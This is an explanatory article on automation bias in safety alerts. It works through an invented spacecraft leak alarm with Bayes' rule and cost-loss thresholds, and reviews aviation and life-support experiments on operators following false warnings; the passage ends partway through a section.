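# Automation bias in life-critical alerts: when operators defer to automated warnings, on Earth and aboard crewed spacecraft

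## What is automation bias, and how does an alert become a decision?

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the available evidence warrants. The output may be an alarm, a diagnosis, an instruction, or silence, which people readily take as a sign that nothing is wrong. Psychologists first studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits, and researchers have since described it in hospitals, air defence and work with artificial intelligence (AI). It is most dangerous when a wrong response can kill and the operator has only minutes to decide.

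In an invented case, a leak alarm wakes a crew member on a space station. She checks the nearest pressure gauge, which reads the normal 760 millimetres of mercury. The procedure for a leak is safe haven, in which the crew moves to a docked spacecraft or a sealed section, ready to leave. If air is escaping, checking the gauge delays that move, but following the procedure on a false alarm would wake everyone and stop the station's work unnecessarily.

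### From sensor to action

Her alarm began with a sensor that converts cabin air pressure into a voltage. If the sensor has drifted out of calibration, every later step relies on a wrong reading, however good the software.

Software then applies a detection rule. One reading cannot reveal a leak, so the computer calculates how fast the pressure is falling. Even with perfect readings, a rule that uses pressure alone cannot distinguish a leak from cooling, because air in a sealed cabin loses pressure as it cools. Near 22 °C, a one-degree drop lowers the pressure by about 2.6 millimetres of mercury even if no air escapes.

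Engineers then set the alarm's threshold. Suppose it sounds when the pressure falls by 1 millimetre per minute. Lowering the limit to 0.5 will catch slower leaks but also wake the crew more often for cool-downs. Raising it to 2 will wake them less often, but the alarm will miss a leak of 1.5 millimetres per minute. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the same trade-off in general terms: a setting that misses fewer events also produces more false alarms.

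The computer must also turn its result into a message. The same measurement can produce "LEAK" or "pressure falling 1.1 mm per minute". "LEAK" leaves out how fast the pressure is falling and adds a cause that nobody measured.

The operator then has to decide how far to trust the gauge. If its scale has a mark every 5 millimetres, a leak at the alarm limit moves the needle by 2 millimetres in two minutes, which is hard to see, and by two full marks in ten. A normal reading just after the alarm is therefore weak evidence against a slow leak, while the same reading ten minutes later is much stronger evidence. If the "gauge" is a screen that draws on the same faulty sensor, the reading is no evidence at all. She needs an independent check, meaning evidence that does not pass through the sensor, computer or model that raised the alert. Even a separate gauge can mislead if a regulator opens after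 the first drop and feeds in stored gas, because the needle then holds steady while the station loses air. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned of this effect in industrial plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control.

Last comes the action. She may judge correctly and still close the wrong hatch, or skip a step she has not practised for months.

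### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Instance on the station |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | An alert when there is no hazard | The cabin cools and the leak alarm sounds |
| Miss | A hazard for which the system gives no alert | Air escapes at 0.8 mm per minute, under the limit, and no alarm sounds |
| Base rate | How often the hazard occurs in a given period, before anyone considers an alert | One real leak in ten years |
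| Compliance | Acting when the system gives an alert | The alarm sounds and the crew starts safe haven |
| Reliance | Taking no precaution while the system is silent | The crew sleeps with the hatches open because no alarm has sounded |
| Commission error | Acting on a wrong alert or recommendation although contrary evidence was available | The crew abandons a module although two separate gauges have held steady for an hour |
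| Omission error | Failing to act on a hazard because the system did not flag it | A needle has sunk by two marks, and nobody acts because there was no alarm |
| Complacency | Checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants | After a quiet year the crew stops comparing sensor and gauge, though the sensor drifts every few months |

Compliance and reliance are neutral terms. A crew that runs for the docked spacecraft during a real leak has complied, and was right to. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Meyer distinguished the two in 2001 and 2004 because an operator's state of mind is different when an alarm sounds than when it is silent. A crew may trust an alarm when it sounds without trusting that its silence means all is well, or the reverse.

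The distinction between complacency and automation bias is less settled. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, observed that researchers had usually treated the two separately, and proposed one model for both. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that the literature remains divided, and they use the terms interchangeably. Keeping them apart is useful in practice because complacency concerns how often a person looks, so it can be present for years before anything goes wrong. Someone who looks at the gauge on schedule can still show automation bias by giving its reading too little weight.

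### Signals, diagnoses and recommendations

A warning tone is a signal that some quantity has crossed a limit. "Leak in the aft module" is a diagnosis, and "Close the aft hatch and go to the docked spacecraft" is a recommendation. A system that diagnoses or recommends is a decision aid, and it takes over more of the crew's thinking than a signal does.

A crew that defers to a signal gives it attention but still has to find out what is wrong. A crew that defers to a diagnosis accepts an explanation and may stop looking for others, such as a fault in the cabin heating. A recommendation also contains a value judgement, because its designers had to decide how much lost work and how much risk from a hurried move to accept in order to avoid a given chance of losing air. Instruments can eventually show whether there was a leak in the aft module, but not whether the designers chose the right trade-off.

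Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), summarising Parasuraman and Manzey's review in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that bias tends to increase when an aid issues specific instructions for action instead of only supporting analysis. Bainbridge had already observed that people who follow a computer's instructions react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than people who work out the sequence themselves, and that they get no practice in working it out. She added that if the operator only carries out instructions, the computer could just as well drive a more reliable device. An operator who is given instructions adds safety only if they can sometimes refuse them, which takes evidence and time.

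### Fixed thresholds and learned models

In the station example, an engineer chose the limit of 1 millimetre per minute. A crew member can look up that limit in a manual and check the pressure record against it by hand. Engineers can also list many of the ways such an alarm can fail: a bad sensor, a badly chosen limit, or a hazard that does not change the measured quantity, such as smoke in a cabin at normal pressure.

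A learned model gets its rule from data. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define machine learning as the development of algorithms and models that learn from data without explicit programming. Suppose engineers train a model on years of records of pressure, temperature, valve positions and fan noise. For each new minute, the model produces a score, perhaps 0.83, and the alarm sounds above 0.8. The threshold now applies to this score instead of a quantity the crew can read from a gauge. The model might distinguish a cooling cabin from a leak, which the pressure rule could not do, and on ordinary nights it might well deserve more trust. The crew can still look for the leak, but it can no longer check how the inputs led to the result.

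Bengio and colleagues call it an out-of-distribution failure when a model fails on inputs, environments or tasks absent from its training. A newly docked spacecraft could cause one by changing the airflow through the station. Fixed rules can also fail in new conditions, but someone who knows the rule can often foresee how. A learned model's score may look the same as usual even after new conditions have made it meaningless.

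Older research on alarms applies only partly to AI. Most experiments used fixed rules, or simulated aids whose errors the experimenters had scripted. Their findings about attention probably hold for AI as well, since a sleeper hears the same tone whatever produced it. The experiments are a weaker guide to whether people can recognise a bad output, because that depends on what they can inspect in the system.

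### Where the idea came from

Bainbridge described the problem in 1983, before it was called automation bias, in a paper about process plants with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who see operators as unreliable try to replace them with automation, but leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. The operators must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

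Bainbridge thought that people were badly suited to monitoring. Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, had indicated that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm with a sound therefore has to monitor for rare faults. But the alarm system can also fail, and Bainbridge wrote that operators will not monitor it effectively after it has performed acceptably for a long time. She added that making them keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

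Bainbridge's more serious irony, about authority, is that the operator must check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than he does. She called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more variables, faster and by more exact criteria than he can, he cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they seem acceptable.

Taking over from an automatic system is also hard. People who control a process by hand keep track of its state as they work, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before a shift to get a sense of it. An operator called in by an alarm lacks that knowledge and, if he must act quickly, acts on minimum information. Bainbridge argued that a person can work out what is happening if the process can wait several minutes, but that the response has to be automatic if failure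 takes seconds. In between, heavily practised responses can "buy time". She also asked that automatic systems "fail obviously", because a gradual failure is harder to notice.

Bainbridge based her argument in *Ironies of Automation* on earlier studies and did not measure how often operators wrongly accept a computer's output. Kathleen Mosier at NASA's Ames Research Center and Linda Skitka at the University of Illinois at Chicago did that work in the 1990s. In *Automation*, her 1998 final report to NASA, Skitka describes four years of joint research on what the group had been "referring to as 'automation bias'", and divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and commission. In the same year, Mosier, Skitka and Heers published a study of simulated flights in which pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computerised displays, could make both kinds of error. Under their definition,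 people show automation bias when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental short cut.

That definition leaves open whether people fail to look at the contrary evidence or look at it and discount it. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when the user follows the system without consulting readily available evidence, and strong automation bias when the user knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. If the crew member never looks at the gauge, putting one beside her bunk might help, but it wouldn't help if she reads the gauge and assumes the computer is right.

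By 2026, assessments of AI had begun to cover automation bias. Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, list it among the risks to human autonomy and describe it as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting contradictory information. They cite earlier research on aviation and monitoring tasks, in which systems without AI led people to overlook problems that weren't flagged and to act on incorrect advice. For AI, they cite studies of assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The annotators were not in danger or responding to an emergency, so the experiment cannot show how strong the effect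 would be during a leak alarm. The finding about effort is still relevant to a station where the crew would have to travel two modules to check the only independent gauge.

### When following a system is not a bias

Deferring to an automated aid often improves overall performance. In one experiment that Skitka reports, 80 students handled 100 events in a simulated flight task. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it was silent on six events and wrong on another six. The students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it, although they did worse than the unaided students on the twelve events where the aid failed. Someone who obeyed the aid blindly would have scored 88, better than the average student without it. The bias shows in the aided students' errors on the other twelve events, which they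 could have avoided by checking their other instruments. Skitka had told them that those instruments were always accurate.

A station crew cannot be certain that a normal gauge reading is correct, because the gauge may be stuck or slow to respond. Whether a crew member should act before checking depends on how reliable the alarm and gauge have been, how often leaks occur, and how much harm a delay could cause. Acting immediately may be the better choice even if the alarm proves false. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore treat contrary evidence as part of the concept of automation bias. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may show automation bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if no such evidence is available. The researchers also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. This exclusion matters when time is short, because someone with three minutes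 to act cannot check a gauge that takes five minutes to reach.

People also rely on automation too little. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes discount its advice even when the algorithm outperforms human judgement. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be there during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

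## When is it right to act on an alarm before checking it?

Acting on an alarm can be right even when the alarm proves false, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether a crew was biased or sensible. A reviewer also needs to know how probable a leak was once the alarm had sounded, which can be estimated with signal detection theory and Bayes' rule. That probability can then be checked against the minimum needed to justify the response, which is found by comparing the harm of responding to a false alarm with the harm of delaying the response to a real leak.

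### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar during and after the Second World War. Its best-known tool is a plot of correct alarms against false ones. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025), Tanner and Swets brought the plot into psychology, and radiologists then adopted it for detecting blurry tumours on X-rays.

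The theory separates a detector's sensitivity, meaning how well its readings distinguish a hazard from its absence, from its threshold. Moving the threshold only exchanges misses for false alarms, as with the station's pressure limit. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives the example of a clinic that follows up every woman with at least a 5% probability of breast cancer. The clinic finds 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of 100 healthy women. If it lowers the threshold to 2%, it finds 95 cancers but wrongly flags 50 healthy women. The clinic needs better evidence to find more cancers while flagging fewer healthy women.

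Where the threshold should lie depends on how common the hazard is and what each error costs. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula:

required strength of evidence = (1 − p)/p × (extra cost of a false alarm)/(extra cost of a miss)

Here p is the base rate. The extra cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is than correct silence, and the extra cost of a miss is how much worse it is than a correct alarm. "Strength" is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the evidence is when the hazard is present than when it is absent. Acting on an alarm for a rare hazard requires stronger evidence, but weaker evidence is enough if a miss would be catastrophic. A leak on a space station is both rare and catastrophic, so intuition is a poor guide to whether the evidence is strong enough to act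 on.

### From an alarm to a probability

In this invented example, a leak occurs on 1 day in 10,000. The alarm detects 99% of leaks and sounds falsely on 1 day in 1,000.

Over a million days there will be 100 leaks, and the alarm will sound for 99 of them. It will also sound on about 1,000 of the 999,900 days without a leak. So 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms are real, which gives the alarm a predictive value (the share of alerts that are real) of about 9%. This figure is easily confused with the share of leaks that the alarm catches, which is 99%.

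Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that makes further evidence easy to add. The odds of a leak after the alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the alarm's likelihood ratio. The odds before the alarm were 1 to 9,999. The alarm sounds on 99% of days with a leak and 0.1% of days without one, so its likelihood ratio is 99% divided by 0.1%, or 990. The new odds are about 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9%.

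An excellent detector can therefore still have low predictive value. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) argues that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of a car's collision alarms will be real, even if the system detects nearly every collision and seldom sounds when there is no danger. How strongly an alarm indicates real danger is a separate question from how drivers and crews change their behaviour after many false alarms.

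### How much certainty an action requires

Suppose that a response has a cost C whether or not there is a leak, and that it completely prevents a loss L if there is one. If the probability of a leak is p, the average loss from doing nothing is pL. Acting is better when pL is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L. Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss model.

Suppose losing the crew and station counts as 10,000 units of harm. Moving to the docked spacecraft does 1 unit of harm through lost sleep and work, so it is right if the probability of a real emergency is above 0.01%. Abandoning the station does 2,000 units of harm, so it is right only above 20%. After the alarm the probability is 9%, which justifies sheltering in the spacecraft at once but not abandoning the station. Meyer and Kuchar's formula gives the same result. It requires a likelihood ratio of only 1 for sheltering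 and about 2,500 for abandoning the station, and the alarm's ratio is 990.

Each limit comes from comparing one action with doing nothing. If sheltering averted the whole loss, nobody would need to abandon the station as well. But the docked spacecraft may protect the crew without saving the station, or a fire or toxic leak may threaten the spacecraft too. If 4,000 units of loss remain after the crew has sheltered, leaving averts only those 4,000, and the limit for leaving rises to 50%.

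Doctors make the same calculation. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes Pauker and Kassirer's method, in which a doctor treats once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty about a suspicious lung lesion before starting chemotherapy.

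Human spaceflight has used graded limits of this sort for debris. *Human Spaceflight Conjunction Operations* (Howorth, 2011) lists the International Space Station's limits as they stood when Howorth led its trajectory operations group at NASA. Above a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, controllers always moved the station if they could and put the crew in the docked Soyuz if they could not. Above 1 in 100,000, they moved it if that was convenient. The C/L rule would give the first limit if a collision were 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre. NASA instead chose its limits by comparing the collision risk that would remain under each one with the number of manoeuvres it would require per year.

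With limits this low, most responses will look unnecessary afterwards. The highest collision probability anyone had calculated for the station by June 2011 was 2%, in August 2008. Controllers moved the station, although the debris had a 98% chance of missing it. By April 2025 the station had made 41 avoidance manoeuvres, according to NASA's newsletter *Orbital Debris Quarterly News*. Most of them probably didn't prevent a collision, but that is not an argument against the rule.

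### What a check adds

Suppose the crew member on the invented station has an independent gauge that is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is a leak. The gauge is 19 times as likely to indicate a leak when there is one (95%) as when there isn't (5%). A confirmation therefore multiplies the odds of a leak by 19, and an all-clear divides them by 19.

| What the crew knows | Probability of a leak | Shelter (limit 0.01%)? | Abandon the station (limit 20%)? |
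|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 9% | Yes | No |
| Alarm, one confirmation | 65% | Yes | Yes, if shelter is not enough |
| Alarm, one all-clear | 0.5% | Yes | No |
| Alarm, two all-clears | 0.03% | Yes | No |
| Alarm, three all-clears | 0.001% | No | No |

In the third row, a good gauge has contradicted the alarm and a leak is now very unlikely. Surprisingly, the crew should still stay in the docked spacecraft, because the 0.5% chance of a leak is about fifty times the limit for sheltering. They have given the gauge its full weight and are staying because they lose little by sheltering, though an observer might mistake their caution for automation bias. They need three independent all-clears before returning to bed.

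That calculation depends heavily on the gauge being independent. A display fed by the alarm's own sensor will confirm the alarm whether air is escaping or the sensor has drifted, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 9%. A crew that mistook the display for an independent gauge would put the probability at 65% and might abandon a sound station. Swets and colleagues warn in general terms that counting the same information twice doubles its influence and distorts the estimate.

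The gauge is also less useful as a check if it shares only some of the alarm's faults. Suppose half of all false alarms come from a shared fault, such as a failure in a common power supply, and the gauge always confirms those. If it wrongly confirms 5% of the rest, it will confirm 52.5% of false alarms overall. Confirmation then multiplies the odds of a leak by 1.8 instead of 19 and raises the probability to only about 15%, below the limit for leaving. Taking more readings doesn't solve the problem. According to Howorth, NASA required several updates on a piece of debris, with predictions varying within expected bounds, before relying on a computed probability. Repeated updates can expose random errors, but not an error that affects every update alike.

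The crew member's own judgement is also a detector. Meyer and Kuchar calculated how well a person and an aid can detect hazards together, using d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average reading with a hazard and the average reading without one. If the person and the aid each score 1, together they can reach about 1.3. If the person scores 1 and the aid scores 0.5, they can reach only 1.08, so the aid helps little. If the person scores 1 and the aid scores 2, they can reach 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing to what the aid could do alone.

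These figures apply to a person who weighs the aid perfectly and has separate information. Meyer and Kuchar show that trusting a weak aid too much can leave the pair worse than the person alone, and that trusting a strong aid too little leaves it worse than the aid alone. In the experiments they review, people tended to give too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. The tasks were simple, such as detecting a sound with the help of a light, and nobody's life was at risk. We can also learn little from yes-or-no cues about how people weigh an AI system that explains its answer. Still, the results make it doubtful that giving a human the final decision automatically improves it.

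### Acting first or checking first

A check also takes time, and during a real leak that time does harm. Call the harm D, and let m be the chance that the check misses a real leak. A crew that checks first and acts only on a confirmation runs two risks. If there is a leak, it suffers D, and with probability m it also suffers the whole loss L because the check has wrongly reassured it. In return it saves the cost C whenever the check gives an all-clear. Checking before acting is better than acting at once only if

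pD + pmL < C × the chance of an all-clear

After the alarm, p is 9%, m is 5%, and the chance of an all-clear is about 87%. For sheltering, the second term on the left is 45 units, which already exceeds the right-hand side of 0.87. The crew should therefore shelter first even if checking took no time, because one all-clear could not justify staying out of the spacecraft. For abandoning the station, if the delay does harm worth 1,000 units, the left-hand side is 135 and the right-hand side is about 1,740, so the crew should check first. Checking is also better than ignoring the alarm, with an expected loss of about 400 units compared with about 900.

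Pauker and Kassirer divided a doctor's choices in the same way, using two limits on the probability of disease, and de Rooij and colleagues give the formulas for them. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower limit, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests and follows the result in between. With the station's numbers, and ignoring harm from delay, a single check before abandonment is worthwhile if the probability of a leak is between about 1.3% and 83%. A check before sheltering is worthwhile only if that probability is below about 0.19%. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies the upper limit to a rapid test for tuberculosis, recommending that doctors start treatment without the test if the disease would be probable enough to treat even after a negative result.

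Sheltering in a docked spacecraft and returning to Earth differ mainly in whether the crew can undo them. A sheltering crew can climb out again, which ends the disruption, but a capsule that has returned to Earth can't take its crew back to the station. Sheltering also makes it safer to investigate, because the crew is at less risk if the leak turns out to be real. It therefore makes sense to shelter first, then check the alarm, and only then decide whether to leave. Howorth notes that NASA had gained a similar option for debris, since controllers could cancel an avoidance manoeuvre almost until ignition.

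An action that is usually easy to reverse can still be dangerous. Closing a hatch, for example, is easy to undo unless it has trapped a crewmate on the side with the leak. SatNews' *NASA's Orbital Debris News…Dodging Deadly Debris = Duck + Cover (Report)* (2014) describes flight rules that called for a manoeuvre when the chance of collision was above 1 in 10,000, unless the manoeuvre itself would bring greater risk. The danger of the action itself belongs in C, and it raises the threshold for acting.

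D also changes with the hazard. A leak does damage from its first minute, but debris does none until it hits. Controllers can therefore keep tracking debris for hours without added risk, as they did in April 2011, when Associated Press (2011) reported an all-clear an hour before closest approach. The danger of waiting rises abruptly at the last moment when the crew could still reach shelter.

### What silence is worth

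Bayes' rule also applies when the alarm is silent. The probability of a leak is then roughly the base rate multiplied by the alarm's miss rate. On the invented station that is 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 100, or one in a million, so the crew can reasonably sleep in its cabins. Without the alarm system the probability would be 1 in 10,000, exactly the limit for sheltering, so ordinary life aboard is worthwhile only because the crew can rely on the alarm's silence.

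But the miss rate of 1% is an average over some set of leaks, and the next leak may not belong to that set. If engineers measured it on fast leaks, and a tenth of real leaks are too slow to trigger the alarm, the risk of a leak when the alarm is silent is about 1 in 92,000, eleven times what the crew believes. If the crew has reason to suspect a slow leak in particular, the silence is no evidence against one. For example, suppose the crew hears something strike the hull, which raises the chance of a leak that day to 1 in 1,000. If the alarm could detect such a puncture 99% of the time, its silence would lower the risk to 1 in 100,000. But if the puncture is too small for the alarm to detect, the risk stays at 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit for sheltering, and the crew should move even though no alarm has sounded.

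Collision warnings have a subtler version of the problem, because a low computed risk can result from poor data. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) analyses this effect, which engineers call probability dilution. The computer starts from an estimate of how far apart two objects will pass and the uncertainty in that estimate. If the estimate is a miss and the uncertainty is small, the probability of collision is small. As the uncertainty grows, collisions make up a larger share of the possible outcomes, and the probability rises. As it grows further, the possible outcomes spread over so large a region that collisions make up a smaller share of them, and the probability falls again.

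The size of the effect can be calculated in the simplified case that Balch and colleagues use, where uncertainty is equal in both directions. If two objects have an estimated miss distance of five times their combined radius, and the standard error of that estimate is 3.5 times the radius, the probability of collision is about 1.5%. With worse tracking and a standard error of 100 times the radius, the same estimated miss distance gives a probability of about 0.005%, which is below the station's limit of 1 in 10,000. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) points out that analysts who take a low probability at face value may conclude that a satellite is safe when it is not.

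Balch and colleagues regard this as a basic defect in using probabilities to express ignorance, and they propose manoeuvring whenever the regions of uncertainty around the two objects overlap. On the Bayesian view, which they say satellite navigators appear to hold, the low probability correctly summarises what is known. On either view, the right response to a low probability depends on the quality of the tracking. If the tracking is good, further data will rarely change the decision, but if it is poor, one more observation could raise the probability a hundredfold, so checking is very useful. There may not be time for another observation, however, and Howorth classes late notifications as "false negatives".

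### How far to trust the inputs

Nobody knows the base rate of a rare hazard precisely. Ten years without a leak would be statistically compatible with leaks on up to about 1 day in 1,200. Engineers estimate the risk from debris with models, which they revise. The National Research Council's *Protecting the Space Station from Meteoroids and Orbital Debris* (1997) reports that NASA required at least an 81% probability that debris would penetrate no critical component in ten years, and calculated that probability from a 1991 model. Later models differed on the amount, speed and direction of debris. The hazard can also change quickly. Howorth counted about 0.8 close approaches a week up to July 2008 and about 5 a week over the following nine months, which included the collision of two satellites.

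Errors of that size matter more for some decisions than for others. If leaks on the invented station occurred on 1 day in 1,000, half of all alarms would be real, which is above the 20% limit for abandonment even without further checks. If they occurred on 1 day in 100,000, only 1% would be real. Sheltering is right in both cases, so the crew can shelter without knowing the base rate well, but it needs to know the rate more accurately to decide on abandonment from the alarm alone.

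The detector's own error rates are easier to measure, at least for a fixed rule under known conditions. The arithmetic is the same for a learned model, but a ratio such as 990 would hold only in conditions like those in which the model was tested. A single accuracy figure would also be of little use to the crew, which has to make decisions at thresholds of both 0.01% and 20%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* recommends scoring such systems over a bounded range of thresholds when people know roughly which thresholds the decision will involve.

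Losses are harder still to weigh, because measurement cannot settle how much each one matters. Even the list of losses is a choice. NASA's *Spacecraft Conjunction Assessment and Collision Avoidance Best Practices Handbook* (2026) counts both the lost spacecraft and the debris from a collision, which endangers other operators. Experienced people also disagree with the formula. De Rooij and colleagues found that calculated limits for treating one form of tuberculosis were around 2–3%, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. Regret explains part of the gap. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, the calculated limit rose from 2.8% to 11.9% when the researchers included cost and regret, but the professionals' own intuitive limit was 52.5%. The clinicians seem to have counted a death from unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. That may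 be an error or a legitimate value, but a commander who felt the same way about a needless evacuation would set a higher limit than the 20% in the example.

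## How often do operators follow a false warning or miss an unannounced hazard?

The calculations for the invented station assume that the crew reads its gauge and gives the reading its proper weight. To measure how often people fail to do this, experimenters give participants a task with a known answer and instruments that show it, then deliberately make the automated aid fail. The simplest measure of automation bias is the share of participants who follow the aid when it fails. This share can mislead because some participants would have made the same mistake without the aid, so a good experiment also includes a group that works without one.

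### Students with a fallible flight monitor

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who did not. The study appears to have used the flight task from Skitka's 1998 NASA report, in which the aid failed on 12 of 100 events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same number of students for the published study as the NASA report does.

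Each student sat at a screen with four panels. In one, the student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. The student also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and another whenever a gauge entered its red zone. The student had to respond to the gauge within the 10 seconds it stayed red. For students with the aid, the fourth panel showed its messages. The session lasted a little over an hour, not counting breaks.

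Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Skitka counted any response, even the wrong button, as a sign that the student had noticed the event, so the gap comes from events that people overlooked. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong directives, which the gauges or the map contradicted. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

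Skitka gave no matching figure for the unaided students, reasoning that nobody can follow a wrong directive without an aid to issue it, but her totals allow a rough comparison. On average, the unaided students responded correctly to 83.68 of all 100 events and to 71.85 of the 88 on which the aid worked, which leaves 11.83 correct out of the 12 on which it failed. The same subtraction gives 5.64 out of 12 for the aided students.

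Skitka and colleagues state in the abstract of their 1999 paper that the unaided participants out-performed the others. They did so on the events where the aid failed, but the aided students had the higher average over the whole session, according to the NASA report. The report's discussion also gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, although their average of 2.44 misses corresponds to 59%. Neither discrepancy reverses the finding that the aided students did worse when the aid failed.

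Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail, and on average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. But they were taking part for course credit, nobody could get hurt, and checking a message meant looking away from the joystick task. A student who decided that a few wrong buttons didn't matter would produce the same data as one who trusted the aid too much.

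In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether working with another person would reduce errors. She gave 144 students a shorter version of the task, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs, all with the aid. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the wrong directives (54%). Adding a second crew member, adding the word "Verify" to each message, and telling people that they must verify made no measurable difference. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under ordinary instructions, but left omission errors unchanged.

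The result for pairs is discouraging because asking a crewmate to confirm an alarm is an obvious safeguard on a station. However, Skitka also gave each co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to imitate other flight-deck duties, so a crewmate whose only job was to read the gauge might catch more errors.

### Pilots and engine fires

Pilots, unlike students, train to cross-check their instruments. Jovchevski and colleagues report a 1992 study in which Mosier and her co-workers gave pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots complied despite contrary indications in the cockpit. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. The 50-percentage-point difference is a better estimate of the automated checklist's effect than the 75%, since a quarter of the pilots would apparently have chosen the wrong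 engine anyway.

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of glass-cockpit pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, included a false engine-fire warning. Following such a warning is less clearly a mistake than shutting down the wrong engine, because a fire can destroy an aircraft and most airliners can keep flying with one engine out.

In the 1998 study, experienced pilots made omission errors more readily than inexperienced ones, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. Skitka adds that a companion NASA experiment found automation bias even in two-pilot crews. Automation bias is therefore not limited to beginners such as the students, although the students' exact error rates may not apply to pilots.

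Simulators also change how people behave. Pilots may be less careful than in flight because they know nobody will die. But they may also be more suspicious of the instruments than they would be after years of normal service, because they know experimenters seldom simulate uneventful flights.

### A simulated life-support system

The closest laboratory counterpart to the station's leak alarm is AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. It automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. The operator must then identify the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60-second repair. An automated aid sounds a master alarm, names the fault and lists the steps to take. Meanwhile, the operator must record the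 carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random.

Participants can verify a diagnosis because each fault produces its own pattern in the tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings. These readings stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, then show for 10 seconds, so experimenters can log what each person looks at (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). They compare the log with the readings that a full check requires: two for the simplest faults, three or four for harder ones, and two readings plus two trial interventions for the hardest. Someone who opens half the required readings scores 0.5.

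The score is close to a direct measure of complacency, but its standard is a complete check of every diagnosis. With a very reliable aid, a partial check may be enough, especially when each check delays a repair. A score of 0.8 could therefore reflect complacency or a sensible use of time.

Two AutoCAMS experiments from 2008 found very different rates of following a wrong diagnosis. In the one by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 5 of 24 participants (21%) followed it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found that 17 of the 23 engineering students whose data they used (74%) did so. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 7% to 42% and 52% to 90%. They do not overlap, however, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups had different training, and one false diagnosis may have been easier to detect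 than the other, so neither figure should be treated as a general rate.

Both experiments linked commission errors to incomplete checking. In the second, 80% of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings needed to refute it. Even before the aid failed, participants who would later accept the false diagnosis opened 49% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% for those who would reject it.

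### What practice with failures changed

Bahner and colleagues tested whether people check more after they have seen an aid fail. All participants first spent four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and all were warned that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid then failed to announce two of ten faults during practice. These participants had to record every fault they saw, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had done. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly during practice.

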